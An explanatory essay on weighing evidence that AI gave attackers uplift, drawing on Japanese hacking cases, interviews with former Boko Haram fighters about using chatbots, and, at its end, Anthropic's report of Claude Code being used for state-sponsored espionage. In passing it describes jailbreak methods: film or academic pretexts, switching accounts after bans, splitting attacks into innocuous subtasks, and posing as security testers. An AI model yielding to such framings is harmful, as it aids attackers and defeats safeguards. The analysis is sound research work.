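# How to judge claims that AI helped someone do harm

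## What it means to say that AI helped an attacker

Claims that AI helped someone commit a crime or carry out an attack come from police forces, AI companies, security firms, researchers, journalists and sometimes the attackers themselves. They became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot, in November 2022, and they concern harms ranging from phishing emails to biological weapons. "Helped" can mean that the attacker asked a chatbot a question, or that the attack would have failed without the chatbot. Evidence that establishes one of these may not establish the other.

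In January 2025 someone took about 7.25 million sets of membership data from Kaikatsu Club, a Japanese chain of internet cafes. Tokyo police later charged a 17-year-old from Osaka, who admitted the charges. According to the police, he had used ChatGPT to create the program behind the theft, as Jiji Press reported in *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). The published account doesn't show whether the chatbot made the attack worse. The boy had started programming in elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition, so he might have written the same program without ChatGPT in about the same time. It might also have taken him weeks longer, or he might have given up.

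### Four claims

Four claims hide in the word "helped", and they run from weak to strong:

- Use: the actor consulted an AI model about the harmful act.
- Contribution: the actor acted on what the model supplied.
- Uplift: the actor did better, faster or more cheaply than the same person would have done with the other help available.
- Necessity: the harm would not have happened without the model.

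A record of the conversation or a believable confession is enough to show that an attacker used AI. Showing that the AI contributed to the attack also requires a link between one of its answers and something the attacker did. People ask chatbots about many things they never do, and an answer can be wrong or come after the plan is fixed. The dates of the conversation are therefore important evidence, as is any detail that appears first in the chat and later in the attack.

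To show uplift, an investigator has to establish what the attacker would have done without AI. Nobody can observe that for a single attack, however detailed the evidence, so the investigator has to infer it from the person's skills, their earlier attempts, or how similar people perform without a model. Necessity is a stronger claim, that the attacker had no other way to do the harm. It can rarely be proved, though headlines often imply it, because an attacker without a chatbot usually still has a search engine, a forum and perhaps a knowledgeable friend.

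In the Kaikatsu case, the police account supports use and contribution, but later reporting makes uplift harder to judge. In July 2026 police arrested a second suspect, then 18, who had taught himself programming from about the third grade and had once come third in a cybersecurity competition. He denied parts of the allegations. Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* adds that someone had shared the program in a group chat, and that the authorities believe others may have taken part, including a boy then in the sixth grade. If that is right, the people in this attack had very different alternatives. The Osaka teenager had years of programming practice to rely on, while a sixth-grader who received the finished program was helped by an older boy, and only indirectly by ChatGPT. Asking whether "the attackers" got uplift ignores these differences.

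A second Japanese case shows how a little more detail helps in judging AI's role. Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old over an attack that cancelled more than 46,000 subscriptions to Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. Police said that he had found the flaw himself by analysing the service's network traffic, and had then used ChatGPT to develop a program that automated the attack, according to The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service*. That account gives some reason to think that AI helped him automate the attack, but none to think that it helped him find the flaw. Someone able to find such a flaw could probably also have written a script to exploit it, so AI may have only saved him some hours, though the police statement doesn't rule out a larger uplift.

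### Uplift and its baseline

Put as a formula:

uplift = performance with the AI model − performance at the counterfactual baseline

The counterfactual baseline is what the actor would have achieved without the AI model, using search engines, manuals, colleagues or other tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a close definition, in which the comparison is with open documents, search engines and ordinary software. This baseline is more demanding than a comparison with someone who has no tools at all, which tells us very little because someone with a chatbot will nearly always do better.

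The formula above subtracts, but Vaccaro and colleagues' main measure is performance with AI divided by performance without it. Suppose AI raises one group's chance of success from 1% to 5%, and another's from 40% to 60%. The first group gained far more by division (5 times against 1.5 times), but the second gained more by subtraction (20 percentage points against 4). The difference is usually the better guide to harm, because victims suffer from the attacks that are added. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same point about risk in general, observing that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. One advantage of the ratio is that it becomes infinite when the baseline is zero, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag that the model has made an incapable person capable. Uplift comes closest to necessity in this case.

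"Uplift" implies improvement, whereas the neutral term "treatment effect" allows for no change or for harm, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out. The difference in the formula can be negative, for instance when a novice follows confident wrong advice. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the label "human uplift study" a misnomer, since some of these studies find no gain. Organisations also use the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, OpenAI has rarely used it, and then to mean the change in performance from one model version to the next rather than a change in what a person can do.

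A harder problem is that the baseline changes over time. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such studies, and one gave the example of research on Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, so a measured gain is a gain over autocomplete. Many everyday tools now include AI, and anyone can download capable models for free. As freely available tools improve, an attacker can do more without the particular model under suspicion. An unchanged chatbot can therefore give large uplift one year and hardly any the next. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts the added risk of a model whose weights anyone can download as minimal if the model only repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also acknowledges that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with such alternatives.

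In a hypothetical example, a novice completes a task 10% of the time with the search engines of 2022, 30% of the time with today's best free model and 35% of the time with a newly released one. The new model's uplift is 25 points over the old search engines and 5 points over the free model, and both numbers are correct. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers shift towards post-AI baselines, each new model can look safe next to the last one while the total danger rises. If every developer compares its model only with the previous release, each may find 5 points, and nobody reports the 25. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says there is some value in comparing a new model with existing ones, but calls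 it a slippery slope to make releases of open models depend on that comparison.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, also lists unaided human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, and a company's own previous model as possible baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers choose different baselines.

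The right baseline depends on the question. To judge whether one company's product made a difference, the baseline should allow for the attacker switching to a rival's product, as many would. If the question is whether AI as a technology has made attacks worse, the right comparison is with a world without AI. A claim of uplift is incomplete without a stated baseline, and most public claims lack one.

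### What can improve

AI can make an attacker more likely to succeed, but it can also increase their speed, scale or confidence, or lower their costs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three effects: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to go after bigger and better defended victims. These effects can move in opposite directions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models a situation in which AI draws less skilled people into the most difficult kinds of intrusion, and assumes that most of these newcomers fail.

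For illustration, suppose that 20 of 100 skilled intruders succeed, and that AI adds 200 novices, of whom 10 succeed. The overall success rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the number of victims rises by half, from 20 to 30. An analyst who looked only at the success rate would conclude that attackers had become less capable.

AI may also improve one step of an attack without improving the attack as a whole. Language models write fluent phishing emails very cheaply, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) suggests that writing the email was probably never what limited phishing, but acknowledges that slow adoption could explain the figures equally well. The 2023 figures prove nothing about later models, but they do show that finding AI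 good at a task is different from finding that it makes a crime more common.

Confidence is the hardest of these gains to measure. *Japan man arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) reports that a man arrested on suspicion of creating a computer virus with several AI systems said, "I thought I could do anything if I asked AI". If a chatbot persuades someone to attempt an attack they would not otherwise have tried, it has made a difference even if its technical advice was poor. Controlled trials, which compare people with and without a model on the same task, generally miss this effect because the researchers tell everyone to attempt the task.

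### Weighing a piece of evidence

Forensic scientists face a similar problem when they report on a fingerprint or a fragment of glass, and they address it by comparing competing explanations. Champod (2016) contrasts two ways to describe glass found on a suspect's clothes. An expert can say that the fragments are consistent with the broken window, or that such fragments are more likely to turn up if the suspect broke the window than if he had nothing to do with it. The first statement can mislead because it covers only one version of events. The UK government's guidance, *Forensic science activities interpretation and communication*, likewise directs experts who evaluate findings to weigh them against at least one pair of mutually exclusive propositions.

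That comparison gives a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence doesn't change how likely the claim is. Multiplying the initial odds (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false) by the ratio gives the updated odds, which can then be converted back to a probability.

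In a hypothetical case, an analyst initially believes there is a 20% chance that AI gave an attacker uplift. The odds are 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25.

The attacker now states, frankly and in detail, that AI helped. Suppose that attackers who got uplift would say this with probability 0.9, and those who did not would say it with probability 0.6. The second figure is high because people tend to credit the tools they used and have rarely tried the same job without them. The ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, and the belief moves only from 20% to about 27%.

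Suppose instead that investigators find a dated chat log in which the model makes an unusual error, and the same error reappears in the attacker's device or code. If the probability of finding this is 0.5 with uplift and 0.02 without it, the likelihood ratio is 25. The odds of uplift rise to 6.25, which is a probability of about 86%.

The result of that last calculation depends mostly on the 0.02, the probability of seeing the copied error without uplift, so that figure needs close scrutiny. The copied error is direct evidence that the model contributed, but it is equally strong evidence of uplift only if people who gain nothing from a model seldom copy from it. A skilled programmer might copy merely for convenience. If the probability without uplift were 0.25, the ratio would fall to 2 and the belief would reach only 33%. A ratio calculated for one of the four claims therefore does not apply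 to the others. Forensic scientists stress the same point about DNA, which may be strong evidence of whose DNA it is but weak evidence of what that person did.

The starting belief matters as well. Someone who begins at 5% and accepts the ratio of 25 ends at about 57%.

Several reports that rely on the same source count as one piece of evidence. If ten newspapers repeat the attacker's statement, the first report justifies multiplying the odds by 1.5, which raises the belief from 20% to 27%. The other nine add nothing unless their reporters found something out for themselves. Multiplying by 1.5 ten times would wrongly raise the belief to about 94%. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists the Bandai Channel attack in its database of AI incidents, in an entry titled *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000 Accounts Affected* (2026). The entry probably rests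 on the same police account as the news stories, in which case it adds no evidence. Its AI-generated summary also leaves out the most useful detail, that the teenager reportedly found the flaw himself.

Recall bias and selection bias distort most of the evidence in this field. Recall bias is systematic error in what people remember or report about past events. For example, an attacker who has since read a great deal about AI may remember the chatbot as more important than it was. Selection bias is distortion that arises because the cases we see differ from the cases we don't see. Police catch only some attackers, and those who take up AI first may already have been more capable or determined, so their results would look better even without it.

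### Who produces the evidence

Evidence about AI's help to attackers comes in seven main kinds, and nearly everyone who produces it has a stake in what it shows. The interests listed below are inferences from each party's position, and they do not show that anyone has misrepresented the evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Who produces it | What a high estimate offers them | What a low estimate offers them |
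|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Suspects, police, and former fighters who speak to researchers | A suspect can shift blame; police can present a new kind of crime | A suspect keeps the credit for their own skill |
| Platform logs (a company's records of accounts, prompts, outputs and tool use) | AI companies | Proof that the model is capable and the monitoring works | Less liability and less pressure for regulation |
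| Attack statistics | Security firms and government agencies | Sales, or a larger budget | Reassured customers, or a defence of existing policy |
| Uplift trials | AI companies, public institutes and academics | Attention and funding for safety research | An easier case for releasing a model |
| Prompt tests (researchers send harmful requests and grade the replies) | Journalists, campaigners and researchers | A stronger story or a stronger case for new rules | For a company, evidence that its safeguards hold |
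| Court records | Prosecutors, defendants, plaintiffs and the AI companies they sue | Prosecutors can show planning; plaintiffs can claim damages | A company can escape damages |
| Incident databases | International bodies and research groups | A reason for the database to exist | Support for those who want lighter rules |

The likelihood ratio should account for a source's interest in making a claim. When a party would make the same statement whether or not it was true, the ratio is close to 1 and the statement can be set aside. A statement that damages the party making it deserves more weight, because people seldom volunteer damaging falsehoods. AI companies are difficult to judge this way because a report that criminals misused their model both embarrasses them and advertises the model. Some also have a more specific interest in a low estimate of how much their model helped. GovAI describes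 safety policies that let a company relax its safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, and the company's own contribution looks small when measured against that competitor.

Researchers also have mixed motives. Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention scientific curiosity and theoretical interest as well as practical defence, and argue that the field has previously put great effort into techniques that attackers hardly used.

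The kinds of evidence also support different claims. A prompt test shows what a model would supply to someone who asked, but it involves no attacker, so it cannot establish even that an attacker used AI. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that such tests stop as soon as harmful text appears and rarely check what a motivated person could find by ordinary search. A case report documents one episode and cannot show how common such episodes are, a limit that Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of faked images. Trials measure uplift most directly, but they use volunteers and stand-in tasks, and the public does not see all of them. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. If those three found more or less uplift than the others, the published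 trials are a biased sample too.

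## Testimony: former Boko Haram fighters on their use of chatbots

Outsiders have mostly studied terrorists' use of AI through what terrorists post online, and most of that is propaganda. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, instead interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgent group in northeast Nigeria, about how the group used chatbots. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published her study in July 2026 as *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*. The title quotes a former commander she interviewed.

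Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Some had belonged to Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), the faction aligned with Islamic State, and others to its rival, Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād (JAS). They said the group had consulted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek before, during and after attacks, on subjects from bomb design to why an assault had failed.

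Juelich does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's abilities, or claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. Daniel Byman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University, goes further in his editor's note to her article *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), which appeared in the online magazine Lawfare in December. He writes that Boko Haram has used AI to "make itself more deadly", a claim of uplift that the interviews alone can't establish.

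### The interviewees and the dates

Former fighters rarely discuss these things with strangers. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and still needed a lot of time to build trust, as she explains in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Her doctoral thesis, *Turbulence and Stability* (Juelich, 2024), was about civilians who cooperate with the group. This background probably made the fighters' accounts easier to get and more accurate. Someone who knows the factions and their commanders is harder to mislead than a visiting reporter, and about two interviews per person gave her chances to return to doubtful details.

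ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. They were well placed to describe how the group used chatbots, because its leaders restricted access to selected users. A lower-ranking fighter passed his question to a commander or specialist, who asked the chatbot and relayed the answer. But a sample of 27 people, many of them close to the subject, can't show how common AI use was across the group. Any interviewee who only received answers also had to take a commander's word that they came from a chatbot.

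Interviews with former fighters also leave out the dead, including any bomb-maker killed by following a chatbot's bad advice, so the survivors' accounts may make AI seem more reliable than it was. People who are still fighting are missing too, and they may include those who found AI most useful.

How researchers reach former fighters can narrow the sample further. RESOLVE Network (2022) published a study based on interviews with 13 former members inside Operation Safe Corridor, a Nigerian state programme for people who leave the group. The researchers chose people who had held different roles, but military intelligence had already judged all 13 to be "low risk". This screening probably excludes many of the people who know most about explosives.

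Accounts of the Cambridge study give different dates for its interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts them in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. Juelich herself gives summer 2025 and early 2026, which should settle the matter, and the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the same two years. Small Wars Journal may have confused the interview dates with the period the interviewees described.

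That period is less certain. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports training sessions in 2023 or 2024 and use of AI as late as mid-2025. The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle* describes methods generally used up to the end of 2024, and ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups that year. If they had all left by then, their accounts of 2025 were second-hand, but it is more likely that a few left later.

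The interviewees were recalling events from a few months to about three years earlier, and the chatbots they described are now old. A former member's account of getting an answer from a 2024 model is weak evidence of how a late-2026 model would respond, because both the abilities and the safeguards have changed. Juelich does not assess whether the group's ways around safeguards would still work.

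Release dates offer a partial check on testimony like this. xAI released Grok in November 2023, so a fighter who remembered using it in spring 2023 would be mistaken. DeepSeek had a website earlier, but its app came out in January 2025 and made it famous outside China within weeks. Its place on the list is easiest to explain if some of the accounts cover 2025. Otherwise, either the group started using it unusually early or someone's memory was influenced by later news.

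### What the accounts support

Juelich's interviewees described five main ways the group used AI in its work. The table sorts these accounts by the strongest of the four claims each one bears on, assuming the speaker is honest.

| Account | Strongest claim it bears on | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger explosives | Uplift, if the blasts grew because of the advice | Experience, better materials, visiting bomb-makers |
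| Smaller attacking units | Contribution | Heavy losses, advice from allied groups |
| Weapons repair and identification | Uplift, mainly in time saved | Manuals, videos, the group's own armourers |
| Dedicated AI teams | Regular use | Prestige, or a wish to please Islamic State |
| Outside trainers | Use, and skill in getting round refusals | The trainers' own military knowledge |

The most serious claim is about explosives. A former member told Juelich that the group's blasts used to be smaller, and that "AI told us what chemicals to put in that made the explosion heavier", as quoted in HSToday. He is clearly claiming that AI contributed, but his comparison of bombs before and after measures uplift only if nothing else changed in between. Bomb-makers improve with practice. He says they had also "studied" the problem, and doesn't say how much of the improvement came from that. Foreign operatives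 were visiting the camps in the same years, and some of them may have known about explosives.

A former fighter's account of smaller units has a similar weakness. He said the group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and that it learned with AI's help that sending 20 is sometimes better. But a commander who has just lost 30% of his men already has a strong reason to try something else, and small mobile units are among the oldest ideas in guerrilla warfare. The chatbot may have put the idea into words, or given commanders an argument to use against colleagues who preferred mass attacks. Either would count as a contribution, but the same change might have come within months without it.

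Uplift is fairly easy to believe for weapons repair, though it is a more ordinary use. Fighters who capture an unfamiliar weapon have no manual for it and may not know its name, which makes it hard to search for. A chatbot can work from a description. One former commander said that users could ask by voice, which would help anyone who reads with difficulty. But the same laptop and internet connection would have given the group search engines and repair videos, so the uplift is only what a chatbot adds to those.

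The AI teams are the best evidence that the groups used AI regularly. A former JAS commander described a unit of 23 people who worked in a solar-powered room, answering questions, analysing information and training senior commanders. Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, adds that the units of both factions included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. An insurgent group has few such people, and assigning them to AI work takes them away from other tasks. This shows that the leaders believed AI was useful. Their belief is weaker evidence that AI actually was useful, since organisations of every kind spend money on technology because others do or because a sponsor recommends it.

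Former ISWAP members described repeated training visits by foreign operatives between 2023 and 2025, one of which brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers supplied laptops with privacy and encryption software, helped set up accounts, and taught jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to answer a request that its safeguards would normally block. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, Islamic State has offered such courses since 2023.

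Two other facts make the training accounts more believable. Former members of JAS, the rival faction, also reported training, but from different contacts, so the two sets of witnesses were probably not repeating a single story. Investigators from the charity Tech Against Terrorism also got into an online forum where supporters of Islamic State taught each other how to get round AI safeguards. The forum doesn't show what happened in a Nigerian camp, but it is evidence, independent of Juelich's interviewees, that people in the wider movement were teaching these skills.

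The trainers make uplift harder to measure. A commander who attended a course got a teacher, a laptop, a paid subscription and a network of people to call when a chatbot refused. If his attacks then improved, a fair test would compare him with a commander who got everything except the chatbot, but the accounts don't include one.

### The motorcycle jump

In the story that journalists repeated most often, ISWAP fighters attacked a Nigerian military base on motorcycles, but the defensive trenches around it stopped them. A former commander told Juelich that the group had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and wanted to do the same. They told a chatbot which motorcycles they had and how far they needed to jump, and, in his words, "it gave us steps on what we have to do". Ndagi (2026), in *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots, Movies To Refine Attack Tactics, Report Says*, adds that mechanics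 then modified the motorcycles for speed and acceleration while fighters rehearsed.

Dexter Ingram, a former US counterterrorism official, writes in *The handler was the app* that riders dug practice trenches and filled them with broken glass and fire. Eighteen fighters reportedly died in training, and eight mastered the jump across them. The riders reportedly jumped the real trenches in a later assault.

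If the commander is telling the truth, the fighters used a chatbot. It probably also helped them, because he describes a specific question, an answer and modifications that followed. The evidence would be stronger if it showed that the chatbot recommended a particular change, such as one to the engine, that the fighters then made to the motorcycles.

Uplift is much less clear, because most of what made the jump work came from people. The film supplied the idea. The mechanics worked on the motorcycles, and they presumably knew how to make one accelerate faster before anyone asked a chatbot. The riders learned by trying. That leaves only the planning for the chatbot to have helped with, such as how much speed a given gap requires. Stunt riders have known this for decades, and the physics is in school textbooks. The foreign trainers matter less here, though they may be why the commander thought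 of asking an AI.

The deaths are hard to reconcile with other interviewees' praise for AI. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former fighter told Juelich. This group had AI advice and still went through a long course of trial and error, with more than two deaths for every rider who succeeded. The testimony is consistent with several explanations. Perhaps without the advice 30 would have died, or the group would have given up. A confident answer may also have persuaded commanders to persist with a bad plan, in which case the chatbot's advice led to 18 deaths before the attack began.

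Eighteen deaths in training are embarrassing for a commander to report, so the admission makes it more believable that the group practised the jump. It adds much less support for the chatbot's part in the story, because there is nothing embarrassing about saying the group used one.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms that involve AI, lists the episode as *Incident 1624* (2026). Its editor provisionally dates the attack to 25 November 2024, based on a Nigerian newspaper report about an ISWAP motorcycle assault on Kukawa, a town in Borno State, in which fighters crossed defensive trenches. The newspaper report does not mention AI. Juelich says only that the episode took place in 2024.

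If the match is right, the newspaper confirms that fighters on motorcycles crossed trenches at Kukawa that day, but not the claims about the film, the chatbot or the 18 deaths.

The match may be wrong, since the editor began with the story and then looked for an attack to fit it. Suppose, for illustration, that a search of the Nigerian press would find a matching report with probability 0.6 if the jump happened, and with probability 0.3 if the story were invented, since Boko Haram often attacks on motorcycles. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so finding a match should raise a reader's probability that the jump happened from 50% to about 67%. For the claim that a chatbot helped, the ratio is 1, because the newspaper would have printed the same report whether or not a chatbot was involved.

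Accounts of the attack's outcome also differ. Ingram writes that the fighters "took the base", but in the newspaper report the governor of Borno State praises the military for a "decisive defeat" of Boko Haram at Kukawa. Both could be partly true, since fighters can cross a trench and still lose the battle, and a governor has reasons to announce a victory. But if the fighters did take a base, the newspaper report may be about a different attack. If they lost at Kukawa, having eight riders who could jump a trench did not win them the battle, so any uplift credited to the chatbot should be smaller.

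The entry lists two reports, Juelich's study and the New York Times article about it, and both rest on her interviews.

### Memory and motive

An honest witness can still be wrong about how much a tool helped, because he has to remember how skilled he was before he had it. In 1984 the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross published an experiment with students who took a course in study skills. The course did not improve their grades. Afterwards the students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, and so believed that they had improved. Students on the waiting list did not show this bias.

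A bomb-maker who spent months learning to use chatbots expects to have improved, and he may remember his old bombs as weaker than they were, which makes the improvement look larger. He may accurately remember how he used the chatbot but greatly overestimate how much it helped. Recall bias is therefore a bigger problem for claims that a chatbot helped someone than for claims that someone used one.

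The interviewer's questions can also alter what people remember. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed this in 1974 by asking people who had watched films of car accidents how fast the cars were going. Estimates averaged about 41 miles an hour when the question used the word "smashed" and about 32 when it used "contacted". An interviewer who asks "How did AI improve your bombs?" suggests that it did. She would learn more by first asking how the bombs changed and why, and seeing whether the witness mentions AI unprompted.

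Former fighters have reasons to exaggerate too. HumAngle's *They Once Fought For Boko Haram. Now They Fight For Nigeria* describes how the Nigerian security forces increasingly rely on defectors. A man who hopes for such work, or for lenient treatment, gains by knowing something valuable, and in 2025 foreigners cared about terrorists' use of AI. Some may want to make their old group sound modern and frightening. Others may find it easier to say that a machine or a foreigner taught them to build bombs than that they worked it out themselves.

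Former fighters also have reasons to play down what they did. HumAngle reports that some who left the group did not trust a formal surrender to the Nigerian authorities, and someone with that fear is unlikely to describe his own part in a bombing in detail. He may say that "they" asked the chatbot when he did it himself. Someone with friends still in the group may leave out methods that still work. There is no reason to think that these motives cancel out the motives to exaggerate.

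The best-known failure of defector testimony is the case of an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball. He sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used his account in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. Inspectors found no such laboratories, and in 2011 he admitted he had made the story up. His technical training had made his false account detailed, and officials took the detail as a sign of truth. Juelich's evidence is better in one respect, because it comes from 27 people in two rival factions instead of one man. Still, people who served together, trained together or talked after leaving can share a mistake, so their accounts are weaker evidence than 27 independent accounts would be.

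### Grading a statement

Intelligence services in NATO countries deal with this problem by giving each report two grades. They grade the source A (completely reliable), B (usually reliable), C (fairly reliable), D (not usually reliable), E (unreliable) or F (the analyst has no basis for judging). They grade the information 1 (confirmed by other sources), 2 (probably true), 3 (possibly true), 4 (doubtful), 5 (improbable) or 6 (the analyst cannot judge).

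Analysts rate a source's reliability separately from the credibility of its information because a dependable source can pass on a false rumour, and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth. Most new sources get an F for reliability, which means only that nobody has yet been able to compare their past reports with what happened.

An outside reader doesn't know who made the statement about the chemicals and has no record of his reliability, so would give him an F. Juelich, who met him and could compare his answers with those of others, might reasonably give him a C.

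The statement makes at least two claims, which deserve different credibility ratings. It is probably true (2) that the group consulted chatbots about explosives, because members of both factions describe AI units that did this kind of work. It is only possibly true (3) that the advice made the explosions larger. This fits the rest of the testimony, but nobody has published measurements of the bombs, and practice or a visiting expert would also explain the change. For an outside reader, the full grades are F2 and F3. A headline saying that AI helped Boko Haram build bigger bombs would give the more dramatic claim without its grade.

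Physical evidence could raise the 3. Army bomb-disposal teams may have records of what the group's devices contained and when. If the contents changed in the way a chatbot had suggested, soon after a dated conversation on a captured laptop, the chatbot almost certainly contributed. Uplift would still depend on whether the group could have found the same advice elsewhere.

### Replies from the companies

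Juelich briefed Google and Anthropic on her findings before publication. Google gave the most specific reply. Its spokesman, Karl Ryan, told The New York Times that its technical experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". He added that Google strictly prohibits the use of Gemini to cause harm.

Ryan objects that Gemini's answers were too vague to matter. This disputes contribution and uplift, but he does not deny that Boko Haram used Gemini. His objection deserves some weight, because Google employs people who can judge technical advice, and former fighters may well remember a vague answer as a precise one. But the interviewees could give Juelich only their recollections of the answers, and a recollection usually has less detail than the original. If Google's experts judged those recollections, they would have found them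 vague whatever Gemini had written. Their finding would mean more if they had looked at the original conversations, and the published statement doesn't indicate that they did.

The objection is also weak because an answer that is too vague for a novice can be enough for an expert who is missing one fact, and Boko Haram staffed its AI units with engineers and bomb-makers. Google's statement also covers only Gemini, while the group switched freely between chatbots from different companies.

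Ndagi reports responses from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI said that using its products for terrorism or violence breaks its rules and that it keeps strengthening its safeguards. Google and Anthropic each said that they build their models to turn down dangerous requests, and that their work on making the models safer continues. These responses are not evidence about what happened in Nigeria, because a company would say the same even if the testimony were entirely true.

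AI companies have also pointed out that some of this information has legitimate uses. Instructions for jumping a motorcycle, for example, would be harmless if given to a stunt rider. This is a fair defence of a model that answered the question, but it doesn't address whether the answer helped ISWAP. It also doesn't cover the requests that interviewees said they made about explosive devices. Interviewees described refusals as manageable. Some said they had presented a harmful request as part of a film or an academic project, or switched to another account when a company blocked theirs.

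### Juelich's case

Juelich mainly argues that others have "significantly underestimated" how widely terrorists have adopted AI and what they use it for, because they looked mainly at propaganda. Her interviews support this well, at least for Boko Haram. Former fighters from two rival factions described specialist units, paid accounts, outside training and rules about who could use the tools. Dismissing all of this would mean supposing that many people invented or misremembered the same kind of organisation.

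The testimony hardly conflicts with terrorists' usual preference for simple methods, though a sceptic might cite that preference against it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, which Byman co-wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reports that guns and several types of bombs account for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Groups often choose low-tech weapons because they are dependable. Most of the testimony is about these same weapons, and a group can keep using them while asking a chatbot for help.

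Juelich calls terrorist use of AI a "present and growing" threat, and told Chow that the stakes are higher now because models are becoming much more capable. The interviews are weaker evidence for growing danger than for adoption, because most of the interviewees left the group in 2024 and can't say whether its use of AI has grown since. The case for growing danger depends on what newer models can do and whether their safeguards hold, which requires other evidence.

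Juelich's December article opens with some of that evidence, a report of 18 November by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. Its investigators got attack plans from four leading chatbots. They used recent models, newer than those her interviewees had used, but only the interviewees had been terrorists. Even together, the two sources don't establish whether there was uplift, because neither compares chatbot users with people who had no chatbot.

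Her practical advice depends less on uplift. She wants AI companies to test their safeguards against organised users who share methods, get coaching, switch accounts and try again after a refusal. The testimony is good evidence that such users exist, and a company that tests only single requests from a lone user would miss them. She also wants governments, companies and researchers to share evidence sooner.

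### What only insiders can describe

Interviews are weak evidence of how much AI helped, but former members can describe things that leave no trace online or on a company's servers. A group publishes propaganda to reach an audience, but it has strong reasons to hide how it repairs weapons.

A company's records also cover only the conversation. They would not show that a question came from a fighter two ranks below the person who typed it, or that foreign instructors had taught that person how to word it. If a user claimed to be writing a film script, the records would contain that claim, but it would take someone who was there to say it was false. The company also would not learn what happened afterwards, whereas Juelich's study includes the deaths of 18 riders because someone who knew about them agreed to talk.

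Former members also described asking several chatbots the same question and comparing the answers to see which revealed the most. OpenAI would have a record of one conversation and Google a record of another, so neither company could tell from its own records which answer the bomb-maker used.

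## Platform logs: Anthropic's report of an AI-run spying campaign

When an AI model carries out an attack itself, each command it issues and each result that comes back passes through the company's servers. The company's records therefore hold much more than when someone only asks a chatbot for advice, in which case they stop at the answer. The best-known case is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic wrote that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, a tool that lets the company's Claude models write and run programs, to spy on companies and governments in several countries.

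The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. The company noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and warning the organisations affected.

By Anthropic's account, human operators chose each target and gave it to a program they had built around Claude. The program broke the attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The operators also pretended to work for security firms testing a client's defences. Claude searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the move from searching to attacking, the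 use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. In a shorter post of the same title, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

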